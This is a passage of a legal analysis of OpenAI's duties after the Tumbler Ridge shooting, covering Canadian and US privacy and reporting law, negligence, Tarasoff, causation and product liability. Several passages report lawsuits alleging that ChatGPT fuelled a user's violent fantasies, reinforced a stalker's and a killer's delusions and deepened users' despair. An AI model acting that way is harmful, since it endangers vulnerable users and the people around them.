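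Van Rootselaar was 18 when she carried out the attack, so in June 2025 she was 17 or 18. Either age made her a child in British Columbia, which defines a child as anyone under 19. In Ontario, the duty to report covers only children under 16. The company's records also contained information about her age. In a ruling of 3 December, the judge hearing the American lawsuits described her as someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). It is unclear whether she had done so by June 2025, or whether the reviewers noticed.

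The harder requirement is a reason to believe that she needed protection as the Act defines it. The Act mainly covers children whose parents abuse or neglect them, or fail to provide necessary health care. It does not treat a teenager as needing protection simply because she may hurt others. OpenAI would have had a duty only if it knew something about her home life as well as her violent thoughts, and the published extracts do not show that it had information about her home life.

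The Act also protects children who are likely to be injured by someone other than a parent, if their parents are unwilling or unable to prevent it. A lawyer could argue that parents who don't know about a threat are unable to protect their children from it. But this would stretch a provision meant for families that fail to protect their children, and OpenAI would still have needed reason to believe that particular children were in danger. It is also unclear whether such a provincial duty binds a company in San Francisco. If it did, the report would have gone to a child welfare official, who could then have decided whether to involve the police.

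A separate federal law from 2011 requires internet services to notify police when they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has used the service to commit an offence involving child sexual abuse material. As it stood in June 2025, the law covered services that provide internet access, content hosting or email, and a chatbot doesn't fit neatly into any of those categories. The law did not require companies to search for the material.

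This law looks irrelevant because OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's account over gun violence. However, The Canadian Press reported that the plaintiffs asked the court to redact "potential minor sexual content" from the chat logs, and Canada's definition of child sexual abuse material includes some written text. The judge refused that redaction, and there is no public evidence that the June 2025 reviewers saw anything that met the definition. If they had, OpenAI's duty would have been to report that content, and the police might have learned of the threats only incidentally.

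### The Stored Communications Act

OpenAI also has to follow American law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects messages that service providers hold for their users. According to Lawfare, it covers electronic communication services, such as email, and remote computing services. *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, the chapter of the US Code that contains the Act, defines remote computing as offering the public "computer storage or processing services". Neither type of provider may knowingly disclose the contents of users' messages unless an exception applies, according to the copy of the statute published by the law firm Combs Waterkotte.

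The exception in section 2702(b)(8) lets a provider give messages to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider doesn't have to be right about the danger. An earlier version required an "immediate" danger, but Congress removed that word in 2002.

If OpenAI's managers sincerely believed there was no emergency, the exception did not apply, and the Act may have barred them from handing over the messages. This is probably the best legal defence of the June 2025 decision, but it is much weaker if the investigators told those managers that the threat was credible and urgent. Another exception covers messages that a provider came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a company that scans conversations for signs of violence can hardly say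 it found them by accident.

The emergency exception also covers only disclosures to a governmental entity, which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so it leaves out the RCMP. On a literal reading, OpenAI could have sent the messages to the FBI but not directly to Canadian police. Evan Solomon told the Senate that OpenAI's system reported to the FBI, and this limit may be why. The Act is less strict about account records, such as a user's name, which on the usual reading a provider may give to a foreign police force. Sending the messages themselves over the new direct line to the RCMP would need another legal basis, perhaps the consent that users give when they accept OpenAI's terms.

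All of this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, which is in dispute. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. She notes that American courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have counted search queries and information typed into online forms as "contents", so she sees no reason to treat prompts and a chatbot's replies differently. She also points to a federal warrant for ChatGPT data that cited the Act, though she concedes that the agent may have copied a standard form. Panellists at an event described by the law firm Perkins Coie agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

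The main difficulty in applying the ban to chats is that, for remote computing services, it protects only content that the provider holds solely to store or process it for the user. Colorado Lawyer notes that services such as ChatGPT retain prompts and replies to improve quality and safety, which gives the other side an argument that the ban doesn't cover them. The article still concludes that the Act probably shields OpenAI from civil subpoenas for the content of chats.

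OpenAI relied on the Act when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley held that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She also rejected its "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law, noting that nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest, The Canadian Press reported. Her ruling makes it harder for OpenAI to present American privacy law as a clear obstacle to disclosure, but it does not establish that chatbots fall outside the Act, because OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy and did not meet it.

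Whether or not the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI has no obligation to tell the police. If the Act does cover it, OpenAI may share messages in an emergency, and if not, OpenAI has more freedom to share them.

Congress already requires online providers to report some crimes. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, they must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to police. The duty arises once a provider has actual knowledge of the material, whether or not anyone is in imminent danger. Since 2024 it has also covered child sex trafficking and enticement. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report.

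A threat to shoot people is not on the list. Even for child sexual abuse material, the statute requires a provider to report an offence only when one has apparently taken place. Reporting an offence that may be planned or imminent is optional. The statute defines a provider using the same two categories as the Stored Communications Act. If a court held that chatbots fall outside those categories, companies would be free to report dangerous users, but they might also no longer have to report child abuse material.

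### How OpenAI came to set its own threshold

When the law permits disclosure without requiring it, the company sets its own threshold for referrals within what the law allows. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that the company is also the first to judge whether a conversation meets the legal conditions. OpenAI's June 2025 threshold used the word "imminent", which appears in neither PIPEDA's emergency exception nor the American one. An emergency normally involves some urgency, so the difference may be small, but OpenAI chose the stricter wording itself.

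OpenAI later loosened its criteria, which supports this reading because the Canadian statute, PIPEDA, had not changed in the meantime. Its last amendment took effect in March 2025, three months before the ban. If the new criteria are lawful, PIPEDA probably did not require the old ones.

Outsiders can't easily check when AI companies decide to report a user. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six major American AI companies and found none that disclosed the specific facts that trigger a referral. No company made clear which document prevails when a broad statement about sharing data conflicts with a narrower safety notice. The study covers only published policies. The companies may have detailed internal rules, but users and legislators can't consult them.

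In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. Cheon and colleagues describe no law that required Anthropic to report her. The case doesn't prove that Anthropic's threshold for contacting the police was lower than OpenAI's, because the woman had named a target and a weapon.

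*Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported*, a commentary on the shooting, argues that ambiguity in privacy law "currently rewards doing nothing". This is partly right, because a user can sue under the Stored Communications Act over an unlawful disclosure, or complain to Canada's privacy commissioner, while none of these statutes penalises a company for staying silent about a planned shooting. But the risk of disclosing is modest, since good faith is a defence under the American statute and the Canadian commissioner cannot impose fines for a breach of section 7(3). Fear of privacy law may explain some hesitation over a borderline account, but not a policy of reporting only imminent threats.

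Parliament had not come close to requiring OpenAI to tell the police either. Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* explains that the Act, a federal bill that died in 2025, exempted private messages and imposed no general duty to search for harmful content. The bill was also aimed at social media, where users share content with each other. Even if it had passed, OpenAI would still have been free to decide in June 2025 whether to tell the police.

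OpenAI has continued to make that kind of choice since the shooting. In September 2026, British Columbia's then attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). PIPEDA allows a company to answer a government request made with lawful authority, but the request alone does not require it to. But the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation. To avoid complying, the company had to ask the British Columbia Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

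## Can victims sue because a company did not warn anyone about a dangerous user?

Victims can sue, and dozens have, but no court has yet decided whether an AI company has a legal duty to the people a dangerous user attacks. Their main claim is negligence, the area of law that compensates people for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. A plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm her. She must also show that the company breached that duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that courts award damages for that kind of harm. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the plaintiffs' weakest points are duty and causation.

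### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

In March 2026 the parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first suit in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, alleging that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan an attack, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the litigation has since moved to the federal district court in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Families of seven people killed or injured sued there in April. On 2 September, 30 people who were present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, also sued there, OPB reported. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

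The province and the local school board filed their own complaint on 21 September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. (The writer is Parminder Kumar Sharma, not Niki Sharma, the attorney general who brought the suit.) The complaint's eight claims have the same headings as the first eight in an April suit by the family of the education assistant who died. The leading claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn law enforcement. Another is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person known to be unfit to have it. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting, and that it publicly undertook to detect and refer threats but did so carelessly. The rest include claims about the product's design and warnings.

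The suits' central allegation is that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to refer the account to the police. Deidre Rushlow, a seventh-grade teacher, alleges that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone in his chain of command made the decision, and that Sam Altman ratified it. She pleads this "on information and belief", the phrase American lawyers use for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove directly. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief, denied that Lehane took part and said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself. His denial leaves open whether somebody else at OpenAI rejected the investigators' advice.

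OpenAI moved to dismiss the suits on 7 December. It told the court that it does not have the special duty to warn that applies to "a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against a readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The latest ruling, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's order of 3 December, dealt only with what the public may read. It did not fully settle that question, because the parties still have to argue about sealing parts of the complete chat logs.

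### Tarasoff and the duty to protect third parties

OpenAI refers to a psychotherapist in response to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision that the plaintiffs rely on. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers picked him up, decided he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered that no one take further steps to confine him. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

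The court rejected the university's argument that its therapists owed no duty to a woman who was not their patient. It held that a therapist's relationship with a patient is one of the special relationships that create an exception to the no-duty rule, drawing on older cases in which doctors had to warn people at risk from a patient's contagious disease. If a therapist concludes, or should conclude by the standards of the profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must therefore use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

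Lawyers often call this a duty to warn, meaning a duty to tell the people at risk, or someone who can protect them, about a known danger. The 1976 duty is wider, because reasonable care may require a step other than a warning. The therapists' professional bodies objected that nobody can reliably predict violence and that patients would stop confiding in therapists. The court replied that it expected only ordinary professional skill, and that the therapists in this case had predicted the violence. It answered the objection about confidentiality by writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

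California has since limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender into his mother's custody although it knew he had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The state Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the local police or parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. The legislature later wrote a similar limit into section 43.92 of the Civil Code. A psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and the therapist can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. OpenAI's wording in its motion closely follows that section.

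For defendants who are not therapists, the current test comes from *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about a coach who sexually abused young athletes. A court first decides whether the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person, or whether some other circumstance created a duty to protect. If not, the claim fails. Otherwise, the court considers whether policy reasons justify limiting or removing the duty. These include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy the conduct was, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. In *Brown*, the sport's national governing body owed the athletes a duty because it could control the coach. The US Olympic Committee owed them no duty, although it had some authority over the governing body.

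### Did OpenAI have a special relationship with the shooter?

The plaintiffs' best argument is that OpenAI was in much the same position as Moore. A young person told it about wanting to hurt people, believing the conversation was private. The company employed specialists to assess such threats, and they allegedly concluded that this one was credible and recommended calling the police. The plaintiffs say a superior overruled them, as in *Tarasoff*. OpenAI also had some control over her, since it could close her account and did. OpenAI may answer that the ban ended any relationship, but Poddar too had stopped seeing his therapist by the time of the killing, and that did not defeat the claim against the university.

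OpenAI can reply that it never agreed to treat her, and that reading someone's messages for breaches of a usage policy does not make a company her doctor. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) supports this argument. The California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, partly because they were not professional therapists. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court found that a website had no special relationship with a user who bought fatal drugs through it. But that website offered its ordinary features to everybody, and the case did not involve a company whose staff had studied a user and judged her dangerous.

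The lack of a named victim may be a bigger problem for the plaintiffs, because *Thompson* is a close precedent in OpenAI's favor. They could reasonably reply that a victim must be identified before anyone can warn them, whereas the police mainly need to know who the dangerous person is. But the *Thompson* court also rejected liability for not telling the police, so the plaintiffs would need a judge to distinguish the case or a higher court to reconsider it. They could point out that *Thompson* involved a public agency deciding whom to release, and that the court worried about burdening such decisions.

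The plaintiffs may also be able to sue without proving a special relationship. California law requires one only when the defendant failed to protect someone from a danger it had no part in creating. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station ran a contest that led teenage listeners to race each other on the roads, and the station was liable to the family of a driver they forced off the highway. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that OpenAI likewise made the danger worse. Claims Journal's *ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She'd Be 'Worshipped'* (2026) reports that a newly unsealed filing describes ChatGPT as having fuelled the alleged shooter's violent fantasies. If a court accepts that, OpenAI could owe an ordinary duty of care without any comparison to a therapist. But the case would then be more about what the chatbot wrote than about the company's failure to warn, which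 would bring in product liability and OpenAI's possible defences under free-speech law and Section 230, the American statute that shields online services from liability for other people's content.

Under current law, the claim that OpenAI should have told the police is probably not the plaintiffs' strongest in California, though it fits most people's sense of what went wrong. The aiding and abetting claim looks weaker still, because California requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong and substantial assistance with it. OpenAI may have known in June 2025 that she was dangerous, but that is not the same as knowing about this attack.

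### The Canadian test and Childs v. Desormeaux

A Canadian court would first ask whether the harm was a reasonably foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct, and whether the parties' relationship was close enough, or "proximate", to make it fair to impose a duty of care. If so, the court would consider whether wider policy reasons, such as the risk of unlimited liability, should still rule out a duty. The Supreme Court of Canada set out this approach in *Cooper v. Hobart* (2001).

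Silence needs something more. In *Childs v. Desormeaux*, mentioned earlier for the rule that there is no general duty to rescue, a guest with a history of drunk driving left a New Year's party where people had brought their own drinks. He drove into an oncoming car, killing one passenger and paralysing another, the teenager Zoe Childs. She sued the hosts. The court identified three situations in which Canadian law has imposed a duty to take positive action:

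- the defendant intentionally draws people into an obvious risk that it created or controls, as when a company runs a dangerous sporting event;
- the defendant supervises or controls a vulnerable person, as a parent or teacher does;
- the defendant performs a public function or runs a commercial enterprise that carries implied responsibilities to the public.

The court said these were not strict categories. The hosts fell into none of them. Childs also lost on foreseeability, because there was no finding that the hosts knew how drunk the guest was.

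OpenAI cannot easily rely on that last point, because its staff had read at least some of the messages. The commercial situation fits OpenAI best. Canadian courts have long held that a tavern owes a duty to other road users when it serves a customer who may drive home drunk. A tavern makes money from its customers, can watch them, and can refuse to serve them. Much the same is true of OpenAI, which had also told the public that it referred serious threats to police. The plaintiffs might add that a minor confiding in a chatbot was vulnerable, though the power to suspend her account is far weaker than a teacher's authority.

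OpenAI would answer that a tavern supplies the alcohol that makes a driver dangerous, whereas OpenAI had withdrawn its service from someone who was already dangerous. It would add that a duty to everyone its users might attack would create the unlimited liability that Canadian courts try to avoid. *Jane Doe v. Metropolitan Toronto Police* (1998) helps both sides. An Ontario court held the police liable for not warning women about a serial rapist, even though the police could not have known whom he would attack next. But the women belonged to a small group, living in apartments with balconies in one part of the city, and the police already had a public duty to protect them. Van Rootselaar's potential victims in June 2025 were a much vaguer group. If OpenAI knew where she lived, the plaintiffs could try to narrow that group to people in her town of a couple of thousand.

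Canadian courts have accepted that a psychiatrist may be liable to a third party. In *Ahmed v. Stefaniu* (2006), Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld a verdict against a psychiatrist who had ended the involuntary detention of a patient who later killed his sister. That psychiatrist had legal power to keep the patient in hospital, and nobody at OpenAI had a similar power. The Canadian test still leaves the plaintiffs more room than California's does, because no Canadian equivalent of *Thompson* is directly against them. But they also have less to rely on, since no Canadian court has extended the duty to a company like OpenAI.

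### How other attacks change the question of duty

OpenAI also faces suits in federal court in Tallahassee over the Florida State University shooting. Mall's and Askins's complaints, both titled *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, name Altman and several OpenAI companies as defendants. In its motion to dismiss a suit in that court, OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting and that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360. The second argument is more persuasive in Florida than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, unless the plaintiffs can show that staff reviewed the gunman's chats before he acted. Florida precedent is also less favorable to plaintiffs. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a state appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff*, even for a psychiatrist.

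In a California stalking case, the victim's identity is not in doubt. A woman suing as Jane Doe says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse about a user whose delusions ChatGPT was reinforcing. The company acknowledged that the report was "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing further (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). Police later arrested the man, who faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Doe did not need a warning, since she had reported the user herself. Her case would depend on whether OpenAI had to protect her in some other way, such as by suspending the account. A court that wanted to extend *Tarasoff* cautiously might find it easier to start with her case than with Tumbler Ridge.

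A third dispute concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal suit by Soelberg's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that OpenAI had objected to a parallel suit in state court on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge was considering whether the two suits could proceed at the same time, so his decision doesn't indicate whether OpenAI owed the mother a duty.

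### Was the June 2025 decision careless?

If a court finds a duty, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI fell below the standard of a reasonable company in its position. Following its own threshold is not a complete defence for OpenAI, because the threshold may itself have been unreasonable. Showing that other AI companies used a similar threshold would not be enough either. Courts in both countries treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they may find that a whole industry has been careless.

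The alleged recommendation is the plaintiffs' best evidence. If the company's own experts advised a referral, a jury may find it hard to believe that one was not an option. OpenAI can argue that reviewers often disagree in hard cases and that someone has to decide. That argument is fair, but it is stronger if the person who decided knew as much about violence as the reviewers who were overruled.

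The word "imminent" in the threshold would also get attention. The Supreme Court of Canada used it in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), which concerned an accused man who had told a psychiatrist in detail how he planned to kill prostitutes in Vancouver. The court held that the psychiatrist could disclose this despite lawyer-client privilege, because the danger was clear, serious and imminent. It explained that a threat can be imminent even if the person means to carry it out much later, as long as it creates a sense of urgency. The court permitted disclosure and did not create a duty to disclose. OpenAI's threshold looks more sensible if its staff understood "imminent" that broadly. A threshold that excluded every attack more than a few days away would be hard to defend.

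Two pieces of evidence that seem damning may count for less in court. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's policy vice-president, wrote that the company would refer the account to police under its new criteria. But Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Altman's apology for not alerting police could help plaintiffs in San Francisco, where a defendant's own statements are usually admissible. But British Columbia's Apology Act prevents courts there from treating an apology as evidence of fault, even one that includes an admission of fault.

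### Would a referral have prevented the shooting?

To prove causation, the plaintiffs must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct and was not too remote from it. California courts ask juries whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but in a case like this that normally includes the but-for test. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that a referral would more likely than not have prevented the attack. Showing that they lost a less than even chance of preventing it is not enough in either place.

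This is demanding because four things would have had to happen. OpenAI's report would have had to reach officers in British Columbia, possibly through the FBI. The officers would have had to take it seriously, have lawful grounds to act, and do something that still made a difference eight months later. If each step was 80% likely once the previous one had happened, the chance of all four would be about 41%. These figures are invented, but they show how the plaintiffs could lose even if a referral was clearly worth making.

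Victims may struggle to prove that a warning would have prevented the harm. In *Tarasoff* itself, the police did receive a report and let the man go. In *Saelzer v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), a woman was assaulted while delivering a package to an apartment complex with a history of crime. The California Supreme Court rejected her claim because she could not show that better security would have stopped her attackers. An expert's opinion that it might have was not enough.

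The RCMP would have had real powers in June 2025:

| What police could have done | What they would have needed | What it might have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the home and talk to the family | No special power, if the family agreed to talk | Her mother might have removed any guns or sought help |
| Take her to a doctor under British Columbia's Mental Health Act | Grounds to believe she had a mental disorder and was acting in a way likely to endanger herself or others | An examination, and detention in hospital for up to 48 hours on one medical certificate or a month on two, with renewals |
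| Search for and seize guns under the Criminal Code | Reasonable grounds to believe that she had a weapon and that this was unsafe; normally a warrant | Removal of the guns, and a court order banning her from having any for up to five years |
| Seek a peace bond, a court order to keep the peace | The attorney general's consent, and reasonable grounds to fear a serious violent offence | Conditions such as a weapons ban, normally for up to a year |

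A gun ban or a peace bond ordered that summer could still have been in force on 10 February 2026. An examination might have led to a brief hospital stay, but that would have ended months earlier unless it led to treatment. None of these powers required charging her with a crime.

The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar before, over a fire and over guns in the home. OpenAI can argue that police already knew she was troubled and lived near guns, and that this had not led them to prevent the attack. The plaintiffs can argue that a referral would have been valuable because of this history. An officer with no file on a teenager may take her violent messages for fantasy, but one who remembered the fire and the guns should have been alarmed. The plaintiffs' argument seems stronger to the extent that the messages were recent and specific. Its strength also depends on where she obtained the weapons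 she used, which the coroner's inquest will examine. If they came from outside the home after June 2025, seizing the family's guns would have achieved little.

Other people's later actions do not automatically free OpenAI from liability. Courts in both countries can hold a careless defendant liable for someone else's deliberate crime if that crime is the very danger the defendant should have guarded against. The same reasoning applies to the Washington man whom prosecutors accuse of helping to plan the attack, because an event can have several legal causes. But the plaintiffs still have to prove that a referral would have worked.

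In *Snell v. Farrell* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada said that a court may infer causation from fairly little evidence when the facts lie mainly within the defendant's knowledge. That would help victims prove what OpenAI knew and when. It would help less in proving what the police would have done if warned, because the RCMP knows that better than OpenAI does. The officers' testimony could decide the issue, and they may be reluctant to say either that they would have stopped the attack or that they would have ignored the report.

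The second account affects the argument in ways that do not all favour one side. It undermines any claim that the ban was an adequate substitute for referring her to the police, since the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. If OpenAI had recognised her when she came back, it could also have made a referral closer to the attack, with more recent messages and evidence that she had evaded a ban. Police would have been more likely to act on that referral, and the effect of their intervention would have had less time to fade before the attack.

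However, if OpenAI is right that it did not know about the second account, claims that depend on that account require a court to accept a duty to look for banned users as well as a duty to report known dangers. OpenAI's lack of knowledge would also weaken the negligent entrustment claim. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also says that she disliked its fall 2025 updates and announced that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, OpenAI had less to detect in the last months, and another company may have had something to detect instead. The drop in use has almost no bearing on whether a referral in June would have worked.

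### What counts as damage?

The law recognises the harm suffered by the dead and wounded. Most of the September plaintiffs may have a harder time if they were not physically injured, because they would be suing over psychological harm. California generally allows people to sue over witnessing an injury to someone else only if they are closely related to the victim and were present at the scene. Students and teachers who were hiding from the shooter can argue that those limits should not apply because they were in danger themselves. In Canada, *Saadati v. Moorhead* (2017) allows compensation for a serious and prolonged mental injury even without a psychiatric diagnosis.

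British Columbia is suing to recover public spending, including the cost of policing, health care, and demolishing and replacing the school. American courts have often refused to let governments recover the ordinary cost of emergency services from the person who caused the emergency, reasoning that taxpayers fund these services for everyone. Sharma notes that the province calls its costs "extraordinary, non-recurring", apparently to avoid this objection. Before suing tobacco and opioid companies, the province passed statutes that gave it a direct right to recover health care costs, but it has no such statute for AI companies. The school board's loss of a building looks more like ordinary property damage, although the decision to demolish it came after the shooting.

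### California or British Columbia?

Before its December motion on the merits, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the San Francisco court to send the cases to Canada. It relied on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge dismiss a case that a court elsewhere is much better placed to hear. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company said the cases involve the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. OpenAI argued that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state."

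This is a respectable argument. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court let American manufacturers move a suit over a fatal crash in Scotland to the Scottish courts, even though American law was better for the victims' families. The Court held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's. Most of the evidence on causation is probably in British Columbia, and a court in San Francisco would have trouble compelling RCMP officers to testify.

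The evidence on breach is in San Francisco, where OpenAI's staff discussed the account and decided what to do. It is also odd for a company to complain that its home court is inconvenient. OpenAI's appeal to British Columbia's interests became somewhat weaker three days after that report, when the province itself chose to sue in California. OpenAI has also argued the reverse in Ontario, where Canadian news publishers sued it for copyright infringement and it said that an American court should hear the case. Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected its challenge in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). The positions are not strictly contradictory, since a copyright dispute about training data has different witnesses from a shooting, but a judge may notice that both times OpenAI preferred a court the plaintiffs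 had not chosen.

Even if the case is heard in California, the court can apply Canadian law to any issue in which British Columbia has the stronger interest. A court in British Columbia would normally apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, which for a shooting in Tumbler Ridge is very likely British Columbia. The plaintiffs have pleaded California law, but if a judge applies Canadian law instead, the *Tarasoff* line of cases may matter less than both sides' filings suggest.

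The choice has large financial consequences. Canadian courts cap compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering at C$100,000 in 1978 dollars, now somewhat over C$450,000. In British Columbia, relatives of someone who has died can recover their financial losses but nothing for grief, so the family of a 12-year-old, who supported nobody, may receive very little. California allows damages for the loss of a child's love and companionship, usually without a cap, and its juries can award large punitive damages. American rules also give plaintiffs wider access to a company's internal documents and let them question more of its employees before trial. Plaintiffs who lose there do not usually have to pay the other side's legal fees.

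California law is less favorable to victims in one respect. Under a 1986 ballot measure, a defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for suffering or lost companionship. A jury could assign most of the fault to the shooter, and the families would be unlikely to collect the shooter's share. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), which concerned an attack outside a bar, the jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker and 20% to the bar. In British Columbia, a blameless victim can generally recover the full amount from any liable defendant, though that amount would be much smaller than in California.

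## Can victims sue over product dangers a company knew of and did not disclose?

Someone who says a chatbot harmed her or her child is in a better legal position than the Tumbler Ridge families. Product makers have long had to warn their own customers about hidden dangers, so she does not have to persuade a court that an AI company owes a duty to strangers its users might attack. Judges have let such claims against chatbot companies go forward, but none appears to have reached a verdict, and the best-known case settled.

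### What a failure-to-warn claim requires

Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California. To win a failure-to-warn claim there, a plaintiff must show that the product carried a danger ordinary users would not have recognised, that the maker did not adequately warn of it, and that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm. She can bring the claim in strict liability, where she normally need not prove carelessness. But in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that strict liability for failure to warn covers only risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when the maker sold the product. If she sues in negligence instead, she must show that a reasonable company would have given the warning.

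The victim therefore doesn't have to prove concealment. If competent testing would have revealed the danger, the company cannot defend itself by saying it never ran the tests. Proof that the company knew still helps her, because it settles whether the danger was knowable and supports a claim for punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

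A design-defect claim is about how the company built the product. In California, a plaintiff can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Plaintiffs usually plead both design defect and failure to warn. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit that pleads both, over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old ChatGPT user. In *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Her complaint has separate strict-liability and negligence counts for design defect and for failure to warn.

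| | Failure to warn of a product danger | Design defect | Failure to warn about a dangerous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did wrong | It did not disclose a danger | It chose an unsafe design | It did not alert police or the people at risk |
| What it must have known | A danger that was known or knowable | Often nothing in particular | That a particular user was dangerous, or facts that should have told it so |
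| Who needed the warning | Users, and for a child usually the parents | Nobody; a warning may not cure the defect | The police or the potential victims |
| What would have prevented the harm | A user or parent acting on the warning | A safer product | Police or potential victims acting on the warning |

OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case is that it could not have known the gunman's plans. That defence is weaker against a claim about how a model tends to behave, because the company can study the model's behaviour before and after release.

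A maker must normally warn the people who will foreseeably use its product. A prescription drug maker can usually warn the doctor instead of the patient, but chatbot users have no such intermediary. If the user is a child, an on-screen notice may be useless unless a parent also sees it. A warning must also identify the danger. Telling users that the chatbot can make mistakes does not warn them of the risk that long conversations will deepen someone's despair.

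The plaintiff must then show that a proper warning would have changed the outcome. A claim can fail because the user already knew of the danger, or never read the warnings the company did give. Some American states presume that people heed adequate warnings, but California's courts have not adopted that presumption.

Canadian law is more favourable to plaintiffs on this point, although victims in the common-law provinces have to sue in negligence. In *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), a woman's breast implant had ruptured, and the maker had received reports of unexplained ruptures that it did not promptly pass on to doctors. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a maker must keep warning of dangers it learns about after the sale. The court asked what this particular patient would have done if warned. It did not make her prove that her surgeon would have passed on a warning, because the maker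 could then have escaped liability through uncertainty created by its own failure to warn.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

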